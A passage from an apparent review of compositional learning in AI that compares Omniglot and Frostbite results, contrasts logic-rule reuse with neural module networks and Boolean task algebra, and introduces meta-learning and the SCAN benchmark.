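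### Omniglot since 2015

Many researchers took up Omniglot, but mostly for an easier task than the original. In *The Omniglot challenge*, Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2019) reviewed the first three years of this work. They had asked for a single model that could do five things: recognise a new character, draw new examples of it, break it into strokes, invent characters for a given alphabet and invent characters freely. No new algorithm had attempted all five. Nearly all the progress was in recognition, and many researchers had made that test easier by taking the choices from different alphabets, so that they were easier to tell apart. They had also added training data by rotating each character in steps of 90 degrees and counting every rotation as a new character.

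To measure the effect of these changes, Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum retested one of the best new methods, called prototypical networks. This is a meta-learning method, in which the network trains on thousands of small one-example recognition problems and so gets practice at the very thing the test demands. It made 4.0 percent errors on the easier version. On the original task it did no better than the ordinary network of 2015, and with only five alphabets it did worse:

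| Learner | Error after 30 alphabets | Error after 5 alphabets (two sets) |
|---|---|---|
| BPL | 3.3% | 4.3% and 4.0% |
| Convolutional network, 2015 | 13.5% | 24.0% and 22.3% |
| Prototypical network, 2019 retest | 13.7% | 30.8% and 29.3% |

The comparison between BPL and the prototypical network is probably the best support for the claim that learning-to-learn works best over parts and causes. Both learned to learn, but BPL, which learned about strokes rather than images, made about a seventh as many errors when both had little experience. However, only BPL had the pen recordings, which makes the comparison less clear. Of the neural models in the review that trained on the original 30 alphabets without added characters, the most accurate had an error rate of 7.3 percent and was also one of the more explicitly compositional. Another network had an error rate of 1.5 percent on characters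 from the same alphabet, which is better than people, but it also needed the rotated characters and artificially distorted images.

Recognising characters has since become too easy to be much of a test. *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (2021) notes that most published work still used the easier version of the task. Sun, Tu and Guyon (2022) offered a harder replacement in *OmniPrint* because recent methods were almost perfect on Omniglot. *Abstracted Gaussian Prototypes for True One-Shot Concept Learning* (2024) describes deep networks as close to optimal at recognising characters from one example, but reports limited success in getting the same model to both recognise and draw them.

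Networks can now also learn new characters without any change to their weights. *Classifying the Unknown* (Simon, Mocaer and colleagues, 2025) describes a model called Rosetta that reads symbols from scripts it has never encountered, using a few examples given as part of its input. In 2019 Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum wrote that they had yet to see deep learning reach human-level performance without explicitly using compositional and causal structure. That argument is no longer safe for recognition alone. But they also made a harder demand, for one model that does all five tasks after about as much experience as a person has, and a high recognition score doesn't meet it.

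Researchers have also applied program induction beyond letters. The survey *Towards a universal language of concepts* (2026) describes robots that learn a concept from schematic drawings and then apply it to real tasks. The robots' system trained on 546 examples of concepts with their programs, so it too needed substantial background before it could learn quickly.

### Frostbite and the speed of learning a game

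Lake and colleagues' second challenge is Frostbite, a 1983 Atari game. The player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes while avoiding birds and bears, and must get inside before time runs out. A single jump achieves little, so a good player has to plan several moves ahead.

The neural network in the comparison is the Deep Q-Network (DQN), which Mnih and colleagues had trained separately on each of 49 Atari games. It did at least as well as a human professional on 29 of them, but on Frostbite it scored less than 10 percent of what the professional did. The professional had about two hours to practise each game, while the DQN had 200 million frames, or about 924 hours of play, and trained on each frame about eight more times from memory.

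Later versions reached 83 and 96 percent of the professional's score by making better use of stored frames and, in the second case, of the network's weights. They still learned slowly. After two hours, the professional's total practice time, the version that eventually reached 83 percent was below 3.5 percent, compared with about 1.5 percent for random play. It reached 19 percent after 116 hours and 46 percent after 231.

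Tomer Ullman and Joshua Tenenbaum, who co-wrote the paper, also tried the game. Each watched about two minutes of expert play on YouTube and then played in a web browser. The professional had averaged 4,335 points over 30 sessions. Ullman scored 3,520 after about five minutes of practice, 3,510 after ten and 7,810 after fifteen. Tenenbaum scored 4,060 after about five minutes and 6,710 after no more than twenty. These trials were informal, both players had a stake in the result, and their scores from single sessions are being compared with the professional's average. Controlled studies of people came later. But the DQN had more than 2,000 times as much practice, and these flaws couldn't explain such a large gap.

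Lake and colleagues stress flexibility as much as speed. They list eleven other goals that someone who knows Frostbite could adopt, including getting the lowest possible score, finishing as close as possible to 300 points without going over, touching every ice floe exactly once, dying as quickly as possible, teaching a friend the game, and beating a friend narrowly enough not to embarrass them.

A DQN would have trouble with these goals because it learns to estimate, for each possible move, the total score it can expect from then on if it plays well. That estimate combines how the game works with what the player wants, so it becomes wrong when the goal changes, even though the ice floes move just as before. A player with a separate model of the game can keep the model and plan with a new goal. This is also reuse, and it resembles using "parent" in several definitions, since the old piece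 stays as it is while something new is built around it. Lake and colleagues find it hard to imagine how else people could switch goals so easily, but they present this as a conjecture and didn't test people or networks on the listed goals.

Lake and colleagues make a similar argument about Go. AlphaGo, the program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had effectively learned from 100 million games or more, while Lee had probably played about 50,000. A skilled player can also adapt to a board with holes in it, or to a version in which the first capture wins. Lake and colleagues expected AlphaGo to need substantial reprogramming and retraining for many such changes.

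The best transfer between games that Lake and colleagues could report came from Actor-Mimic, a method by Parisotto and colleagues. One network learned 13 Atari games by imitating expert networks, with about 18.5 hours of play for each game. It then learned new games faster than a DQN that started from random weights. Scores that took the DQN four or five million frames (roughly 20 hours of play) took the pretrained network one or two million (5 to 9 hours). This was forward transfer in a network without separate parts or rules. Lake and colleagues say that people reach the same scores in a few minutes, though their evidence is anecdotal. Game-playing systems have improved a great deal since then, so these figures describe only the networks of that period.

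### A lifetime of experience

One objection is that the comparison is unfair. A person learning Frostbite has played other games and spent years watching things move, fall and collide, while the DQN starts with almost nothing. Lake and colleagues quote a reviewer of an early draft who suggested that people and the DQN may be solving different tasks, rather than the same task in different ways. Some advocates of deep learning also count evolution as a very long period of training. On this view, a network with the same history might learn new games just as quickly.

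Lake and colleagues agree with the reviewer and say their point is that people learn so fast because they never start from scratch. A machine meant to learn like a person should therefore face the same kind of problem, which is how to apply a large body of earlier knowledge to a new task. The interesting questions are then what form that knowledge takes and how the learner acquired it.

This is a good reply, but it changes what the Frostbite figures can prove. If people's advantage comes from what they already know, the gap between two hours and 924 hours is evidence that prior knowledge matters, but not that this knowledge consists of recombinable parts. A network with a lifetime of relevant training might close the gap with some other kind of knowledge. Testing the form of the knowledge requires giving different learners the same amount of experience and seeing who benefits most. The experiment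 with five alphabets comes much closer to doing that, so it is better evidence for Lake and colleagues' main claim than the more striking Frostbite figures.

Lake and colleagues sympathise with the hope that much larger datasets, richer tasks and more computing power will be enough, but they doubt that it is realistic. Training changes a network's weights but not its overall design, and they suspect that no amount of data will produce the right representations if the design is wrong. Evolution could try out different designs over millions of years, whereas they argue that deep learning algorithms don't yet do this and rely on human researchers to find better designs. Their worry was reasonable in 2016, but they offered no proof, and several commentators took the opposite view.

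### From causal programs to logic rules

Lake and colleagues write mostly about programs, parts and causal models, and don't argue for logic rules in particular. Their main example is a program that moves a pen. *Building Machines that Learn and Think with People* (Collins, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up that Tenenbaum co-wrote, still describes people as building and editing theories of the world "expressed as programs".

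Reuse is also only one of the ingredients Lake et al. list. They give equal importance to causality and to two abilities that appear early in childhood, intuitive physics and intuitive psychology. Intuitive physics includes the expectation, already present at two months, that objects persist and move along smooth paths. Intuitive psychology is the understanding that other people have goals and beliefs. Both could help a beginner at Frostbite. Someone who sees an expert steer around the birds can infer that birds are dangerous without touching one. In their reply to the commentaries, Lake and colleagues agree that people also learn the game by watching someone play or hearing an explanation, and that their list of ingredients was incomplete. Ullman and Tenenbaum had watched an expert before their own quick trials, which may explain some of their speed.

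Lake and colleagues take no position on whether people are born with these abilities. They call something a "core ingredient" if it plays an active part in learning by the time a person meets a new character or game, whether it is innate or learned. They also allow that future neural networks may acquire all the ingredients, whether designers build them in or the networks learn them from related tasks. A critic who expects a general network to develop compositional knowledge through training could therefore accept most of the paper, but disagree about how likely that is and how much training it would take.

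Some later authors nevertheless cite the paper in support of reusing logic rules. In a 2025 paper about learning rules over a sequence of tasks, He and colleagues say that one can always build a new logic rule from existing ones, and that a rule learned in one task transfers naturally to another in the same domain. They then cite Lake and colleagues for the view that "this ability" to transfer knowledge and keep learning is essential for human-like AI.

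The subject changes from rules to learners between the second step and the third. Lake and colleagues consider it essential that a learner can find the right prior knowledge and learn faster because of it.

The citation has some merit. Lake and colleagues say that a model of the mind's full compositionality "must include explicit representations of objects, identity, and relations". Logic rules have all three, and few other notations fit the description so well. In the rule for "grandparent", the variables stand for objects, "parent" is a relation, and the repeated Z expresses identity.

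But logic rules lack other things that the argument relies on. The definition of "grandparent" determines who counts as one, without describing any process that produces the facts. Rules can describe causes, but ILP doesn't require them to. An ordinary rule also has no equivalent of BPL's knowledge of variation, which greatly improved its accuracy. And BPL has to find the strokes in an image, whereas an ILP system usually receives facts such as mother(ann, bob), in which somebody has already picked out the objects and relations.

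He and colleagues also appeal more directly to psychology, writing that cognitive scientists have argued that people learn and reason symbolically. They support this with a quotation saying that symbolic models "were the dominant computational approaches of cognition". The quotation is evidence of which models researchers used to prefer, not of how people learn. Their own system uses a neural network architecture called a Neural Logic Machine, and they acknowledge that people can't extract readable rules from it. The system arguably has as much in common with the networks that Lake and colleagues hoped for as with a library of written rules.

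One can therefore fairly cite Lake and colleagues for the claim that human-like learning depends on transferring knowledge that can be recombined. They don't show that this knowledge takes the form of logic rules, and their best experiment is about pen strokes. To extend their argument to rules, someone would have to give a rule learner a test like BPL's five-alphabet test and show that the learner matches people on new tasks after a comparable amount of experience.

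## Reusing neural modules, and how it differs from reusing rules

An ILP system can do little with a photograph until someone has turned it into facts such as red(block1) and next_to(block1, block2). Researchers who work on neural modules want to reuse trained parts of networks without this conversion.

### The case for modules

*Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks* (Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2015) builds on the common practice in computer vision of reusing parts of networks across tasks. Engineers who needed a network for a new visual task often started with the early layers of one trained to classify pictures, which shortened training and improved accuracy. Questions about pictures also share parts. "Where is the dog?" shares one part with "What color is the dog?" and another with "Where is the cat?", so a module that finds dogs should help answer many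 questions.

Modules take raw images as input and learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small adjustments to weights to reduce errors. They also need no hand-made vocabulary. An ILP system must have "red" in its background knowledge or define it from other predicates, while a module for "red" can start with random weights and learn to detect red things because that helps the whole network answer questions correctly. The module outputs a graded score, so a red block in shadow might get 0.6 instead of 0.9, whereas a list of facts either includes red(block1) or doesn't.

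*Modular meta-learning* (2018) also argues that a learner that stores its knowledge in modules can keep adding to it over a long time without forgetting earlier concepts, and that its designers need to supply only a few lines of code describing how the structure may change.

### A new network for each question

Andreas and colleagues built a system that assembles a separate network for each question, such as "Is there a red shape above a circle?"

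1. A standard grammar parser works out which words depend on which. The system strips away minor words and keeps a short expression, roughly is(red, above(circle)).
2. The form of the expression determines the modules. Each innermost word becomes an "attend" module, which looks for something in the picture. A word that modifies one result becomes a "re-attend" module, and a "combine" module merges two results. The outermost module gives the answer. It is a "measure" module for yes-or-no questions and a "classify" module for all others.
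3. The system connects the modules and runs the network on the picture.

The result looks like this:

```
measure_is( combine_and( attend_red, reattend_above( attend_circle ) ) )
```

The module attend_red produces a heat map, a grid of numbers laid over the picture, with high values where it detects red. The module attend_circle does the same for circles, and reattend_above shifts those high values to the area above each circle. Then combine_and keeps the places that have high values on both maps, and measure_is turns what remains into "yes" or "no".

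In training, the system compares only the final answer with the correct one and adjusts the weights of all the modules it used. Nothing in training specifies that attend_red should look for red or that combine_and should find an overlap, and the names are just labels for the researchers' convenience. But because attend_red has the same weights in every question that mentions red, it learns to do something useful in all of them. Andreas and colleagues call their approach compositional but "crucially not logical", because the modules pass only continuous quantities to each other until the final answer.

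They tested the system on SHAPES, a set of 244 yes-or-no questions about 15,616 simple images of coloured shapes. It answered 90.6 percent correctly, compared with 65.3 percent for an ordinary network and 63.0 percent for always giving the most common answer. When they removed the longest questions, which need six modules, from the training set, the system still answered 89.7 percent of them correctly, so it could combine familiar modules in longer arrangements than it had trained on.

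Photographs were much harder. On a collection of more than 200,000 images with questions written by people, the assembled networks alone answered 42.7 percent of the questions correctly. A network given only the question got 48.8 percent, since one can often guess the answer without the image, such as that a bear is brown. Andreas and colleagues therefore averaged the modules' answer with that of a network that processed the whole question. The combination reached 55.1 percent on the final test, one percentage point above the best earlier system.

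The parser caused much of the trouble. It reduced "What is flying?" and "What are flying?" to the same expression, although the right answers are "kite" and "kites". It also turned "Are these people most likely experiencing a work day?" into be(people, likely), which loses the point of the question. *Visual Question Answering* (2016), a survey of the field, calls parsing the bottleneck of the method. Andreas and colleagues had removed the hand-made vocabulary for pictures, but they still relied on a hand-made procedure to turn sentences into layouts.

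### Adding modules over a lifetime

Andreas and colleagues trained all their modules together, but a learner that trains on tasks one at a time risks catastrophic forgetting. Mendez and Eaton (2020), in *Lifelong Learning of Compositional Structures*, address this by separating the step of choosing modules from the step of changing them.

In one version of their method, each module is a layer of a network. Every task uses the same modules, but mixes them in its own proportions at each depth:

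```
output at depth j = w(1,j) × module 1 + w(2,j) × module 2 + ... + w(k,j) × module k
```

The weights w at each depth add up to one. They describe how a task uses the modules, much as the body of a rule describes how it uses predicates. The learner proceeds as follows:

1. It trains on the first few tasks together (four in the experiments), with a fixed random arrangement that puts the same modules in several places. This encourages modules that work in more than one position.
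2. When a new task arrives, it freezes the modules and learns only the mixing weights.
3. Every so often, it freezes the mixing weights and adjusts the modules. It can use the usual remedies for forgetting, such as replaying old examples.
4. It also tries out one extra module, training alternately with and without it, and keeps it only if it improves accuracy on examples held back from training.

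Mendez and Eaton ran this on a sequence of 40 tasks that mixed handwritten digits, items of clothing and species of birds. All the learners in this comparison replayed old examples:

| Learner | Accuracy on all 40 tasks | Accuracy on the bird tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Modules, with new ones added | 86.5% | 74.2% |
| Modules, fixed number | 82.1% | 65.5% |
| Modules and mixing weights trained at the same time | 72.8% | 47.6% |
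| One network for all tasks | 47.4% | 7.1% |

Each bird task had ten species, so the single network did worse than guessing. Learning how to use the modules before changing them added more than nine points over having modules alone. Modules may not help when the tasks are very similar. In predicting exam scores at 139 London schools, one simple model used for all the schools made slightly smaller errors than the modular learners.

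Another variant froze its modules after the first few tasks. On the digit tasks, it reached only 84.1 percent when it could not add modules, but 99.1 percent, the best result of any version, when it could. The version that adds modules is the closest neural equivalent of a rule library, since old modules stay unchanged as new ones accumulate. It needed far more modules than the versions that adapted old ones.

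It is harder to establish whether such modules do the same job everywhere. Mendez and Eaton trained networks to draw the digit 4 and varied how strongly they used one of the modules. Using it more strongly made the lines thinner on both tasks they examined. But at the earliest layers the digit disappeared, while at the deepest it only became slightly sharper. The module had a recognisable function, but its effect depended on the layer where it was used. They say they lack a proper measure of how compositional their solutions are.

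### "Red neighbour" as a rule and as a module

Take the concept of a red neighbour. As a rule, it says that Y is a red neighbour of X if Y is next to X and Y is red:

```
red_neighbour(X,Y) :- next_to(X,Y), red(Y).
```

As a module, it receives a heat map that marks X and produces one that marks the red things beside X. Suppose that both work well, and that a new task asks for the red neighbours of a thing's red neighbours. The rule learner writes:

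```
second(X,Z) :- red_neighbour(X,Y), red_neighbour(Y,Z).
```

Replacing a predicate with its definition doesn't change the rule's meaning, so anyone can work out in advance what the rule returns, even in odd cases. If X is itself red, it counts as a red neighbour of its own neighbour, so the rule returns X along with the others. A programmer who doesn't want this can add the condition that X and Z are different.

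The neural learner feeds the module's output back into the module. During training, the input always marked one object clearly. The output it now receives might have 0.8 on the right block, 0.3 on a nearby orange block and a faint smear in between. Training did not determine what the module should do with such a map. It might ignore the orange block or mark everything red beside it, and it might or might not return X. The only way to find out is to run it on many pictures.

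On the other hand, the module found the red neighbours in a photograph, while someone had to supply "red" and "next_to" before the rule could be applied. If that person mislabelled the orange block as red, the rule would give wrong answers too. But the rule wouldn't add errors of its own, whereas a chain of modules can. If five modules are each right 95 percent of the time and their mistakes are independent, the chain is right only about 77 percent of the time.

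Modules also connect differently from rules. A rule can be combined with any other rule that uses the same predicate names with the arguments in the same order. A module passes on a list of numbers, or vector, and training usually determines what those numbers mean. For example, one training run might produce a detector that outputs redness and then roundness, and a second module that reads them in that order. Another run might produce a pair that uses the opposite order and gives identical answers. If an engineer connects the detector from one run to the second module from the other, the new network classifies red squares as round and not red.

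The same can happen with any reversible linear change to the numbers. If f is the detector, g is the reader and A is the change, then

```
g(A⁻¹(A(f(x)))) = g(f(x))
```

so a network with the detector A∘f and the reader g∘A⁻¹ behaves exactly like the original. Training on answers alone can't distinguish the two, and parts taken from both won't fit together unless somebody finds A. Rules have a similar problem when two sets of records list the arguments of "parent" in different orders, but a person can see that mismatch and correct it in one line. Andreas and colleagues avoided much of the difficulty by making most of their modules exchange heat maps, in which each number belongs to a known place in the picture.

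| | Logic rule | Neural module |
|---|---|---|
| What the learner stores | A definition | A fitted function, in the form of weights |
| Interface | Named predicates with ordered arguments | Usually vectors whose meaning comes from joint training |
| What guarantees a new combination | The definitions of its parts | Nothing in general |
| Outside the training data | The same definition applies, right or wrong | The output can be arbitrary |
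| Effect of later training | None, unless the learner edits the rule | The weights may change, unless the learner freezes them |
| How the learner selects parts | Search through combinations | A parser, or mixing weights learned by gradient descent |

The last row shows an advantage for modules. With 100 stored predicates, there are a million candidates for a rule with three conditions. With 100 modules and three layers, Mendez and Eaton's learner would have 300 mixing weights, and it could improve them all at once instead of trying the combinations one by one. However, it would have to run every module at every layer during training, and it might settle on a poor mixture.

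### Does someone have to supply the layout?

The 2022 survey *How to Reuse and Compose Knowledge for a Lifetime of Tasks* sorts modular methods partly by whether designers specify the structure or the methods learn it. Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues tested how much this matters in *Systematic Generalization* (2018). They made pictures of five scattered letters and digits, and asked questions such as whether an A is to the left of a B. The 36 symbols and four relations allow 5,040 questions.

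In the hardest version, each symbol appeared on the left side of a question with only one partner on the right. For example, the training set might include many pictures for "A left of K" and "A above K", but no question that paired A on the left with any other letter. The network was trained on 144 questions and tested on the other 4,896. A person who knows the letters and the word "left" would find the new questions no harder than the old ones, but a network can get them wrong if it learns that any question starting with "A" is about K.

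Bahdanau and colleagues compared general networks with networks of three modules. In the tree layout, one module detects the first symbol, another detects the second, and the last compares their positions. In the chain layout, each module passes its result to the next. The tree answered almost every new question correctly, while the chain did barely better than guessing, although it had the same kinds of modules and learned the task easily when trained on all the questions. Among the general networks, FiLM had an error rate of 34.7 percent and MAC had 13.7 percent.

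The comparison between tree and chain is the most informative part of the experiment, because it shows that dividing a network into modules does little good if the connections don't suit the task. Bahdanau and colleagues therefore let the network choose between the two layouts during training. The outcome depended heavily on how likely the tree was at the start:

| Starting probability of the tree | Error with one module design ("Residual") | Error with another ("Find") |
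|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31.9% | 47.5% |
| 50% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| 90% | 0.2% | 0.4% |

A ten percent chance was generous, because a realistic task has a huge number of possible layouts, not two. In a further experiment, the researchers fixed the tree but let each module learn which word to respond to. The error rate was 27.2 percent on the hardest version, but nine runs out of ten were nearly perfect when each symbol had two partners instead of one.

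So the right structure doesn't always have to come from a designer. Slightly more varied data was often enough, and even MAC got its error rate down to about half a percent in 3 of 15 runs. In those runs, some units had come to focus on the first symbol and others on the second. But neither result was reliable with the least varied data, where reuse would be most valuable.

### Does training produce the right modules?

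Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, asked whether modules divide up the work sensibly when the division isn't specified. They created artificial tasks, each using 2 to 32 simple formulas. In the simplest kind, the correct output is a × x₁ + b × x₂, and a label on each example determines which a and b apply. An ideal network would give each formula its own module.

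Mittal and colleagues trained about 20,000 models of four types. The first was an ordinary network not divided into modules. In the second, each module produced an answer and a confidence score, and the network averaged the answers, weighted by the scores. The third chose modules based on the label alone, so the numbers x₁ and x₂ couldn't affect the choice. In the fourth, the researchers assigned one module to each formula themselves.

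Networks with assigned modules usually performed best, with the largest advantage when there were many formulas, and they also learned faster. Modular networks that had to learn their own division of labour outperformed ordinary ones only slightly. With few formulas, ordinary networks were often just as good or better. The self-organised modules frequently collapsed, with some doing nothing while others handled several formulas, and this got worse as the number of formulas increased. This happens partly because the network multiplies each module's answer by its share of the confidence, so a module with a share near zero receives almost no correction in training and has little chance to become useful.

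These were favourable conditions, with unlimited data and exactly as many modules as formulas. But Mittal and colleagues didn't tune the training for each type of model, and better methods might find the division more often. *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity* (2024) supports this possibility. On an artificial task with sine waves, a plain modular network did worse than an ordinary one, but it did better when its modules were given specially chosen starting weights. On a task where each input contained several photographs, the same method made each module respond to a single photograph before any training on the task itself.

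*On The Specialization of Neural Modules* (2024) studies the problem mathematically, using simple linear modules. A modular design guarantees that a network has parts to combine, but not that each part learns to do something useful. Some of the data sets mixed a pattern that would carry over to new cases with input features that identified particular examples. The networks used both, and didn't generalise.

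A network with the right division into modules can generalise well beyond its training data. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) considers functions that process two inputs separately, add the results and then transform the sum, such as a bell-shaped surface that depends on x₁² + x₂². Any network of reasonable size can fit such a function within the training range. The experimenters built the correct separation into one network by giving each input its own channel. This network also gave good results far outside the training range, and its channels had learned the two squares.

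In *Discovering modular solutions that generalize compositionally*, Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023) worked out when a network can find modules for itself. A "teacher" network, whose modules they knew, generated examples of many tasks, and a "student" network had to recover the modules from those examples alone. They proved that, under certain conditions, the student can do this without training on an exponential number of module combinations. For example, twenty modules that can each be on or off have more than a million combinations, and the student would not need to train on most of them.

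The student recovers the modules only up to a linear transformation, so each of its modules may be a blend of the teacher's. The student's mixing weights can compensate for this, but a person who took out one of its modules might not find a single recognisable skill in it. Schug and colleagues also found that networks could discover modular solutions in several more complex environments when the conditions held.

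*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) applies a similar approach to language models. In its account, training must first recover individual skills and the mechanisms that pass intermediate results between them, and these must then fit together in new combinations. A recovered module works wherever its prerequisites hold, while a memorised reasoning pattern that mixes several skills stays tied to the context in which the model learned it. The theory gives sufficient conditions for recovery but does not show how often ordinary training meets them. Built-in modules may not be necessary, since *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* reports that standard networks can generalise to new combinations if training covers enough of the possible tasks.

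### Learned skills that combine by logic

Learned functions do come with a guarantee in one well-studied case. In *A Boolean Task Algebra For Reinforcement Learning*, Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman (2020) showed how an agent can combine skills with AND, OR and NOT and solve the resulting task without further training.

For example, suppose an agent is in a building with four rooms, each with a goal in the middle. It has learned to reach either of the top rooms and, separately, either of the left rooms. Its new task is "top AND left", which only the top-left room satisfies. An ordinary value function, the kind of reward estimate that a DQN learns, isn't enough for this task. From the bottom-right room, the agent would have learned to go to the top-right room for one task and the bottom-left room for the other, and neither skill includes a route to the top-left room.

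Nangue Tasse and colleagues therefore have the agent learn a separate value for every goal, including goals that the current task doesn't reward. Suppose each step costs 0.1, a wanted goal gives 2 and an unwanted one gives −0.1. If the agent is 16 steps from the top-left goal, 8 from the top-right, 10 from the bottom-left and 2 from the bottom-right, its values are:

| Goal | "Top" | "Left" | "Top AND left" (the smaller value) |
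|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Top right | 1.2 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Bottom left | −1.1 | 1.0 | −1.1 |
| Bottom right | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 |

The top-left room has the largest number in the last column, so the agent goes there. For OR, the agent takes the larger of the two values instead. For NOT, it adds two values, the one the goal would have if every goal were wanted and the one it would have if none were, and then subtracts the goal's current value. "NOT top" therefore gives the top-left goal 0.4 + (−1.7) − 0.4 = −1.7, which is correct for an unwanted goal 16 steps away.

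With these operations, the two skills cover all 16 possible sets of wanted rooms. In a larger version with 40 goals, the agent needed seven base skills, while an earlier method that could only combine tasks with OR needed 40. The approach also worked in a video game where neural networks learned from pixels. After learning to collect blue objects and to collect squares, the agent could collect blue squares. It could also collect objects that were blue or square but not both.

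The proof assumes that all the tasks share the same places and moves, and that each move always has the same effect. Only the rewards at the goals may differ between tasks, and each goal must have one of two rewards. The values must also be exact, whereas a trained neural network only approximates them.

Under those assumptions, *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra* (Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof, 2026) proved that the agent needs to learn only two tasks, one in which every goal is wanted and one in which none is. The route to a goal is the same whether or not the task rewards it, so each goal has only two possible sets of values, one for when it is wanted and one for when it isn't. To solve "top AND left", the agent finds the goals that are on both the "top" list and the "left" list, then looks up the "wanted" values for those goals and the "unwanted"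 values for the rest. The logic is applied only to lists of named goals, and the learned functions supply only the values.

The method fails when moves have uncertain effects. Suppose a slippery shortcut leads to goal A half the time and goal B the other half. An agent that wants only one of these goals should take a longer, safer route to it. An agent that would be happy with either should take the shortcut, but neither of the separate skills includes it. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof proved that, in the worst case, every non-empty set of goals has a different best move. With 16 goals, there are 65,535 such sets.

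In Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof's experiments with a 16-goal building, both methods came close to the best possible results when the agent rarely slipped, but fell further short as slips became more common. They suspect the original method declined faster because it passes approximate values through one operation after another. Negation causes the most trouble because it combines three approximate values, whereas AND and OR only select one of their inputs. The difference between the methods disappeared in the video game, where the combinations were shorter.

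The Boolean task algebra combines learned functions, which a neural network can represent. They combine reliably because the designers fixed what every number refers to and proved that the operations preserve that meaning. This makes it hard to describe the contrast between rules and modules as simply one between symbols and neurons. Rules can also stop combining reliably when two tasks use the same predicate in different senses. Reusing either rules or modules safely requires an interface that keeps its meaning across tasks and a reason to expect that combining parts through it will give the right result. Logic provides that reason for any rules whose predicates keep their meaning, while designers of neural modules have so far had to establish it for each kind of task.

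## The case for letting a general network learn to reuse

Systems built from rules or modules usually need someone to decide what the reusable parts are or how they fit together. Two of the 27 commentaries on Lake and colleagues' 2017 article argued that a general-purpose network would find reusable structure without this help if it trained on enough related tasks. Some of the best evidence for this view later came from Brenden Lake, the article's first author.

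### Objections to building structure in

In *Building on prior knowledge without building it in*, Hansen, Lampinen and colleagues agreed that people learn quickly and use their knowledge flexibly, but they wanted to explain these abilities without assuming that knowledge comes in symbolic parts. One of them, James McClelland, had helped train the past-tense network in the 1980s.

Hansen and colleagues argued that such parts leave too little room for context. For example, cutting grass and cutting a cake call for different tools and movements, so a single stored rule for "cut" would need a growing list of exceptions. They credited recent progress in computer vision and machine translation to networks that had given up symbolic composition altogether.

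They also thought that searching for programs was impractical outside narrow problems, because the number of candidates grows too quickly. In their view, Bayesian Program Learning (BPL) worked on handwritten characters only because its designers had chosen starting knowledge that suited those characters. That left the origin of the knowledge unexplained. Evolution may have prepared people for some tasks, but writing is too recent an invention for evolution to have prepared them for it.

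Botvinick, Barrett and colleagues (2017) at DeepMind, the company that built the DQN and AlphaGo, had fewer disagreements with Lake et al. In *Building Machines that Learn and Think for Themselves*, they accepted the list of ingredients, including compositionality and causality, but wanted machines to build their own models with as little hand engineering as possible. Researchers can write down a model of pen strokes, and for physics they can borrow from a mature science, but it is much less clear how they would model human dialogue, Japanese cuisine or ice skating. Even playing Frostbite may draw on what a person knows about igloos, cold water and polar bears.

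Botvinick and colleagues also questioned the comparison between BPL and neural networks. Rezende and colleagues had built a network that could draw plausible new examples of a character after seeing one. Lake and colleagues objected that the network needed extensive pretraining before the test. Botvinick and colleagues answered that BPL also depended on pretraining, that of its designers, who had drawn on their own long experience to build it. Rezende's network could also learn to generate faces without a change to its design, whereas BPL's strokes are useful only for drawing.

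This weakens the evidence from the five-alphabet test. BPL far outperformed networks trained on the same characters, but the test doesn't count the designers' experience. Lake and colleagues' claim, however, was also about the form of the knowledge. BPL's designers encoded their experience as strokes and relations, and its error rate rose fourfold when they allowed only one stroke per character. A critic still had to show that a network could learn something equally useful for itself.

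Botvinick and colleagues accepted built-in assumptions that are general and leave the details to learning. Image-recognition networks already had one, that an object stays the same when it moves to another part of the picture. DeepMind had also built networks with the built-in assumption that a physical system consists of interacting objects, and these networks could make predictions for numbers of objects they had not been trained on.

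### Lake et al.'s reply

In their reply, Lake and colleagues noted that some critics accused them of assuming too much innate knowledge and others too little. They stayed neutral on where the ingredients come from, and argued that once an ingredient is known to work, researchers can investigate how a machine might learn it. They agreed that machines should learn for themselves where possible, as children do. But children may manage this only because evolution has done much of the engineering. Lake and colleagues also pointed out that AlphaGo's designers had given it hand-made features of Go, such as the number of stones a move would capture.

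Lake et al. turned their earlier doubts into a clear prediction that compositionality, intuitive physics and intuitive psychology were unlikely to emerge from gradient descent in a fairly generic network.

Lake et al. were more flexible about symbols, writing that researchers could put the ingredients into a symbolic system, a neural network or a mixture of the two. If a network without obvious symbols succeeded, they expected supporters of symbols to point to internal states that worked as symbols. That may be true, but it makes the claim that minds need symbols very hard to test, since any successful network could count as having them. The prediction about generic networks is much easier to test.

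### How slow training could produce fast learning

Hansen and colleagues conceded that most deep networks of the time, including the DQN, didn't build on earlier learning. They proposed training networks on many partly related tasks, as people do. Someone learning chess finds out who won, but also predicts the opponent's moves and hears a teacher explain tactics. Each activity provides feedback, and the learner's internal representations have to work for all of them. Hansen and colleagues cited a network that was trained to translate between several pairs of languages and could then translate between a pair it hadn't been trained on.

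Meta-learning applies this idea to learning itself. Training consists of many small tasks, called episodes. Each has a few study examples and a query, which is a new question that the network can answer only by using the examples. The training procedure looks for weights w that make the following average small:

```
average over episodes of  error( network_w(study examples, query), correct answer )
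```

The weights change slowly, over thousands of episodes. In the version relevant here, unlike in MAML, they don't change within an episode. The study examples are part of the network's input, and the network has to use them immediately. If the network does well on new episodes, its slow training has produced a way of learning fast. Botvinick and colleagues saw this as a way to give a network prior knowledge without building it in by hand.

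Episodes can also be designed to reward reuse. If "dax" means yellow in one episode and red in the next, memorising a meaning for it is useless, but a network can always work out the meaning from the study examples and apply it wherever the query uses the word. The network can therefore learn to reuse meanings without having a separate part for doing so.

### Why "jump twice" was hard

Lake and Baroni (2018), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, tested networks that had not had this kind of training. They created SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands such as "walk left and jump twice", each with one correct sequence of actions. The commands use only 13 words, and they follow simple rules:

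```
actions(X twice)   = actions(X) actions(X)
actions(X after Y) = actions(Y) actions(X)
```

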